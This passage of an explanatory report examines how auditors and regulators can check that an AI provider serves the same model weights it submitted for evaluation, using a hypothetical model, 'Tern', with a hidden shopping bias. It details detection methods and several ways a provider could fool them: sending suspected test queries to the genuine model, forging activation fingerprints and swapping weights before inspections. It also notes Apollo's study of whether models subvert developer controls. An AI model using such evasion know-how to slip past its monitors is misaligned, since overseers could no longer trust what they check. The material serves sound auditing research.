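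Four answers are far too few to rule out chance. With a larger set, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate D after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, she reports a difference.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of several models. It was much weaker when the only change was rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples. This is encouraging for Tern's auditor, since the tainted conversations may have slightly altered the model's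 answers on subjects other than shopping.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test. They found that 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights. One was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. The test cannot show why a service differs, and some causes may have been innocent.

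### A provider that expects a test

Those companies had little reason to expect an equality test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that tries to avoid detection. The provider could replace the advertised model with a compressed copy, which gives similar answers, or use a substitute for only some requests. It could also recognise likely test questions and send them to the genuine model, or withhold technical information that would help an auditor.

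The equality test could detect the substitution when every answer came from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When only one answer in five came from the copy, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. With smaller models, it rarely detected even a complete switch to the 8-bit copy.

Other methods that use only a model's text did no better. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name does not reveal whether it has been compressed, and a system prompt can make it give a false name. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are much more informative, but some services do not publish them. A dishonest provider could also supply genuine probabilities only when it suspects a test. Cai and colleagues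 concluded that no software method they tried was reliable against a determined provider, and favoured attested serving.

An 8-bit copy is hard to detect because it is meant to behave like the original, so the result does not show that an auditor would miss every partial substitution.

### Counting answers that do not fit

Honest services can run the same model with different settings. One is the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words. A service may also discourage repetition or add a system prompt. An equality test against a single reference can mistake any of these choices for a different model, but a test that tolerates them all may miss a real substitution.

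Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this problem by measuring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. The surprise of a token is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the claimed model gave it. The auditor runs her reference copy over the answer, adds up the surprise of its tokens and computes

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the total surprise of an answer under the copy should average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer that scores 58 has a *z* of 3.6. The auditor calculates *z* for every answer and finds the single temperature that brings the average closest to zero. This adjustment removes much of the effect of an honest change of settings, which tends to shift all the answers together. An answer from another model often remains surprising at any temperature. The auditor flags a possible substitution if more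 answers have a *z* above 3 than she would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Mei and colleagues, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, tested services that offered two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table gives the power of the test for some of the substitutes when they supplied 10% of 200 answers:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Up to 30 tokens per answer | Up to 400 tokens per answer |
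|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model with a different design | 89% | 100% |

Mei and colleagues' test had power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Doubling the number of answers to 400 raised the two figures in the first row to 62% and 93% but left the zero in the second row unchanged. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that they classified as honest. They based that classification on each service's documentation and a short check of its settings, so they could not be certain which weights it ran. They constructed the partial substitutions by mixing real answers from the substitute with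 answers they had generated from the claimed model.

An equality test adapted to tolerate the same range of settings detected none of the 10% substitutions on which it was compared. That zero may be more relevant to Tern's auditor than the many high scores in the table, because Tern's clean sibling, whose training left out only a few thousand conversations, could resemble Tern even more closely than one release of Qwen resembles the next.

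### How many answers the auditor needs

A calculation shows why partial substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose the auditor scores each answer, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the substitute's answers score 0.5 higher on average than the reference model's. She can generate as many answers as she likes from her own copy of the reference model, so she knows its average score precisely. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the substitution.

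The average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. If the service is honest, its average will be more than 1.645/√*n* above the reference only 5% of the time, so the auditor sets her threshold there. To cross that threshold 90% of the time, the true shift *d* has to exceed it by another 1.282/√*n*. This gives

*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) / *d*)²

If the company swaps every answer, the average shift, *d*, is 0.5 and the auditor needs about 34 answers to detect the swap. If it swaps one in ten, the average shift falls to 0.05 and she needs about 3,400. If it swaps one in a hundred, she needs more than 340,000.

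*API-TAIL* can work with 200 answers because it counts unusual ones instead of averaging all the scores. Suppose 40% of a substitute's answers have a *z* above 3, compared with 0.1% of the claimed model's. If 10% of the answers come from the substitute, 200 answers will include about eight with a high score, while an honest service would usually produce none. But if the substitute's answers are only half a standard deviation more surprising than the genuine ones, fewer than 1% of them will score above 3, and the count will give the auditor almost no evidence of substitution.

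The auditor's choice of questions matters as much as the statistics. If the company uses the biased model only for shopping, and 2% of questions are about shopping, an auditor who asks about everything needs about 86,000 answers to detect it. If she asks only about shopping, she needs 34, but she would first have to suspect that shopping was the problem.

### Checking each token

The auditor can learn much more from each answer if she can reproduce the service's random choices. A computer generates these from a starting number called a seed. In the usual method, it adds a random amount to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same weights, settings and seed can repeat the calculation and predict nearly every token.

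The auditor's predictions will not be perfect, because rounding differences between machines can change which of two close candidates is chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same software answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and still produced 80 different answers. The paper therefore measures how far each token's total falls below that of the auditor's own choice. If her copy gives "market" a total of 2.3 and "outlet" 1.9, the gap is zero when the service answers "market" and 0.4 when it answers "outlet". Rounding usually causes small gaps, so a high average over many tokens suggests a different model or different settings.

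The auditor can run her copy over a finished answer in one pass, which is faster than generating it. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of an honest service's tokens matched her copy's. With 300 tokens, the method could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly (a score above 0.999 out of 1). For the largest model, it needed about 1,000 tokens to detect every 4-bit copy with false alarms below 1%. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

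The auditor can use this method on ordinary conversations only if they know how the company's software picks tokens and customers can choose the seed. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues used this shortcut to check five public services that offered a Llama model. Two came close to the versions they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest company could evade this check by using the genuine model whenever a customer sets the temperature to zero and the biased one otherwise.

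In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the service record the 128 largest activation values in the model's last layer for every 32 tokens and compress them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor computes the same activations with her copy of the model and checks them against the fingerprint. In their experiments, this method detected every change to the model, the system prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. One of the altered prompts told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health, which is close to what Tern does with shops. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect.

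These fingerprints have a more serious weakness if the company is hiding a bias. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fingerprints show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. Tern's company could have the biased model write an answer, run the audited model over it, and submit a valid fingerprint. Having to run both models would defeat the purpose for a provider trying to save money, but a company that wanted to steer shoppers might be willing to pay for both.

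### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning along with the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose hiding a mark in that summary. For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary. She then trains an adapter that makes the model favour those words when it writes summaries. After release, she counts those words in the published summaries to check whether the claimed model wrote them.

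Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, with a substitute writing half of the summaries. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of the substitutions, depending on the subject, and 87.4% in the hardest single case. When another model rewrote the summaries, the average on mathematics questions fell to 79%. An attacker who trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries got up to 62.9% of its forgeries accepted.

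The auditor can check a summary without the weights, but the company has to run her adapter. The mark also provides no evidence about the answer itself if a different model can write that answer. Tern's company could use the biased model for shopping advice and the audited one for summaries, and every summary would pass.

### Small changes, rare triggers and recognised tests

If the company served Tern's sibling to everyone, the auditor could collect thousands of answers and look for small differences across all subjects, but she would also pick up harmless ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that running one model with different but legitimate software changed its output about as much as a form of compression they wanted to detect. To avoid accusing honest companies, the auditor has to tolerate differences of that size, and she may then have to tolerate a slightly fine-tuned model too.

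Collecting more answers does not help if the company switches models only when it sees a rare trigger. All the other answers come from the audited weights, so there is no difference to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the equality test on three "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer official models such as GPT-5. It cautions that passing shows only that a service's answers matched on the samples tested. The study used the official service as its reference, so the test could not have revealed a substitution by the official provider.

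The company might also recognise the auditor. A new account looks suspicious if it sends the same question ten times or asks questions from a well-known benchmark. The auditor can write new questions, spread them over many accounts and ask each only once, as *API-TAIL* allows. But the company still sees every question before it decides which model will answer.

### Checking real conversations afterwards

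The company loses that advantage if the auditor chooses which answers to check after users have received them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of computers its organisers did not control. These computers generated answers and sent fingerprints of the kind Ong and colleagues designed. Verifiers could then check a random selection of the answers, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. The computers' owners could not tell which answers would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

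Tern's auditor could ask volunteers for some of their past conversations. Alternatively, the company could commit to a record of each day's answers before she picks some at random. She would also compare the record with copies that users had kept, in case the company had left answers out or logged false ones.

If 2% of all answers were biased shopping advice, a random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, but they would be hard to notice because six odd answers barely change the average of 300. The token-by-token check is more likely to catch them, since the biased model may name a shop that the audited copy would almost never have chosen with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of token choices and found that averaging the gaps could fail to detect it in their noisiest model. When they counted only the largest gaps, they detected the fault perfectly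 with 10,000 tokens.

Users would have to agree to let the auditor read their conversations. The company would also have to record the seed, settings and full system prompt for each answer, which it may refuse to do unless a contract or the law requires it.

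## What do auditors and regulators now require developers to prove?

An auditor can insist on hashes, training records or attested servers only if a contract or law entitles her to them. In 2026, some developers gave outsiders more access than before, but the terms made public so far seem to rely on the developer to identify each checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues provide a useful standard for judging these arrangements because they state what kinds of dishonesty an audit could still miss at each of their four assurance levels.

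### The four assurance levels

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about the weights | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several checkpoints that the company makes available | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, a statistical comparison of the audited and deployed models | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
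| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, proof of training, accounts of computing use | Tampered monitoring, collusion, compromised chips |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, dismantled sample chips | Wholly new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography |

Level 2 is the first level that tests the deployment claim. The auditors develop a statistical signature of the model they examine and check whether the public service matches it. This should expose a company that shows its auditors an unusually good version of its model but carelessly serves the public a different one, though Tern's clean sibling might still pass. The auditors assume that the systems they did not sample resemble the ones they did.

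At level 3, the auditors could certify that the company had done no undisclosed training above an agreed threshold. Tern's tainted fine-tuning would probably fall far below that threshold. The auditors would be more likely to learn about the fine-tuning from employees, since they could interview any relevant employee and read internal messages about safety. Someone other than the audited company would also have to pay the auditors.

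Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing, and several audit teams that work independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties and expect governments would need to take part.

In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods, and they wanted the most advanced developers to adopt it soon. With significant investment, they thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had already tested some of the technology by running trial evaluations inside NVIDIA enclaves that protected both sides' secrets, but only with small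 systems that were not in commercial use.

### Evaluations under the developer's terms

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under conditions close to level 1. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could send prompts to both online and read the model's raw reasoning, but its list of what OpenAI provided does not include the weights. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it.

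OpenAI itself labeled the first model as the final checkpoint. An evaluator in METR's position could check such a label with fairly little effort by saving the model's answers and later comparing them with those of the public service.

METR had used a broader approach earlier in the year to avoid judging a company by one product. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. This reduces the risk that an audit covers only a company's best-behaved model. However, each company still identified its own most capable models and approved which of its private information METR could publish.

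The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave researchers tightly limited access to OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues report that it covered seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The magazine Mother Jones reports that the three researchers at first had only two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

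The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack, so they could not test whether any model OpenAI later offered for audit behaved like it. They may still have learned a good deal from the records about what the agents did, which was the purpose of the investigation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such access could help an auditor find a cleaned checkpoint, because she may be able to browse the company's stored models and find a sibling it didn't offer her. The value of Anthropic's pledge will depend largely on whether evaluators can search for checkpoints themselves or have to ask for them.

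OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its descriptions of their work at length in his newsletter, thezvi:

| Assessor | Main question | Models covered | How it examines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developer's controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, with some training checkpoints | Its own tests, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
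| METR | How have models misbehaved in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Relevant checkpoints from that run | Samples of the checkpoints' answers, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Selected public and unreleased models | Its own tests, OpenAI's tests and their results |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Models in training | Its own software for analysing internals |

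Only Goodfire's work is clearly white-box. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. The other three can learn a lot from the training records, but as far as the descriptions show, they test models by prompting them. None of the four has the stated task of checking whether the public gets the same weights.

Transluce could probably run such an equality test without a new agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December with access to "a handful" of models, and may use some of their own tests. They can publish results only about released models. Comparing one of the released models they access on site with the public service would show whether the two are the same. The test would not help with the model that OpenAI uses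 only internally.

All the assessors work within limits that OpenAI sets or has to agree to. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions. But Transluce accepts no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

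Apollo Research has similar rights. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. A dishonest company could easily find a security reason to withhold a particular checkpoint. Apollo could then report the refusal, and readers would know to be suspicious of that checkpoint but not what it contained.

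OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, in one of seven principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if an auditor found that Tern's company was serving the wrong weights, the company could use the time to put the right ones back. The auditor would need to secure her evidence first, for instance by publishing a hash of the answers she had collected.

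### The dispute over access

Critics objected at once that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments and OpenAI's reply that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

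Transluce partly agrees with the criticism, saying in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to act. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September. The accord is voluntary, but there was considerable political pressure behind it.

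OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of the limits. Its internal messages contain trade secrets and private remarks about colleagues, and spies would be likely to target an outsider with free access to its systems. But for an auditor who suspects weight substitution, messages could be more useful than another month of testing. If an engineer at Tern's company had written "send them the version without the shopping data", that message would have settled a question that might remain open after thousands of test answers.

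By early December, Apollo itself was complaining about the scope of the audit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which side has read it correctly. Either way, the written scope matters, because a developer can narrow an audit after it has started if the contract doesn't name the models and training stages.

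Level 2 therefore seems to have missed its target date. The November agreements include several of its features, such as time on site, internal documents and conversations with staff. They appear to lack the comparison between audited and deployed models, which needs little access and costs far less than the rest. Level 3 looks even further away, and early 2027 now seems unrealistic for it. It would give auditors the authority to examine any system or decision, while OpenAI's assessors are still negotiating over individual models.

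### What the law can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that these assessors lack. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently refusing this access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

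None of these three articles expressly requires a provider to prove that the model it submits is the one it serves, but a provider can be fined for a false answer. If Tern's company told the AI Office that the clean sibling was Tern, it would be supplying misleading information and arguably also failing to give access to the right model. The Office could probably use Article 91 to ask for hashes, training logs and a signed statement about which weights were on the servers. To keep up the deception, the company would then have to lie in writing about specific facts, which is riskier than not saying which weights it served.

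The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on safety, but only for models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators in many cases, and to update their reports to the AI Office if later changes to a model, such as further training, seriously undermine the original conclusions. This comes closer to requiring that the deployed model match the evaluated one, but it relies on the company to report changes.

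This part of the code might not apply to Tern. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk covers models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, so training 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but a preference for certain shops is unlikely to persuade it to do so.

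California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that passed off a cleaned checkpoint as its real model to hide a dangerous ability might well break this rule. Hiding a commercial bias would instead raise questions under consumer protection law.

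In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has ruled on the claims yet. Unlike a voluntary auditor, a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and can punish witnesses who lie under oath. US regulators had comparable leverage over Volkswagen.

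### Penalties and surprise visits

A large fine deters cheating only if the company thinks it might get caught. Suppose Tern's company has an annual turnover of €10 billion, so that its maximum fine under the AI Act is €300 million. If the company puts the chance of discovery at 5%, its expected fine is €15 million, and the shopping bias might easily earn more. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would increase the expected fine as much as multiplying the maximum fine by ten. The company would also fear for its reputation, and its managers would fear for their jobs, but these fears also depend on the chance of discovery.

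Unannounced visits could make discovery more likely. An inspector at Tern's data centre might pick 30 servers at random and compute the hash of the weights in each one's memory. If a tenth of the servers ran a biased version, she would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. She would need her own means of reading the memory, because the company's software could report a false hash. She would also need to arrive without warning, because a server can load a file the size of Tern's within minutes, and the company could swap the weights while she was signing in. Old logs, backups and what employees remember are much harder to change in that time.

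A simulation supports keeping the dates of checks secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, modelled a company that files 12 reports and overstates its results by five percentage points in each. An auditor who checked four of the reports, on dates the company did not know, detected the overstatement in all 30 runs, on average between the second and third report. In another test, a rule that flagged any report based on too small a sample caught misreporting at the first check. However, the simulated auditor knew the true figure for every report she checked, and Tern's auditor would not have that certainty about the weights.

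### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can tell an auditor about a checkpoint she doesn't know exists, which no test of the file she was given can reveal. OpenAI's rules make this harder. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

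These rules protect the company against rumours and misunderstandings, since an engineer may be wrong about a project she has only heard of. But they work poorly for exposing fraud, because they alert the suspect to the source. An auditor of Tern would do better with a confidential channel and the right to follow up a tip by requesting particular records without explaining why.

In October 2026, three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report lost their jobs at OpenAI. Thezvi reports that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration, and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. All three criticised the November agreements and argued that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with the company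 for small improvements in access the week he left, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

A company must be able to discipline employees who leak secrets, and former employees with a grievance are not neutral witnesses. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage others from talking to auditors, because people outside the dispute cannot easily tell which kinds of sharing are safe. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, but an engineer who wanted to reveal a bias towards a sister company's shops would have to look for protection elsewhere.

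Such discouragement could have a large effect. Suppose 20 people at Tern's company know that the auditor received the wrong checkpoint, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. Telling fewer people could have a similar effect. If only three people know, each with the original 5% chance, the chance of at least one report is about 14%, and handing over a sibling that already exists might not take more than three people.
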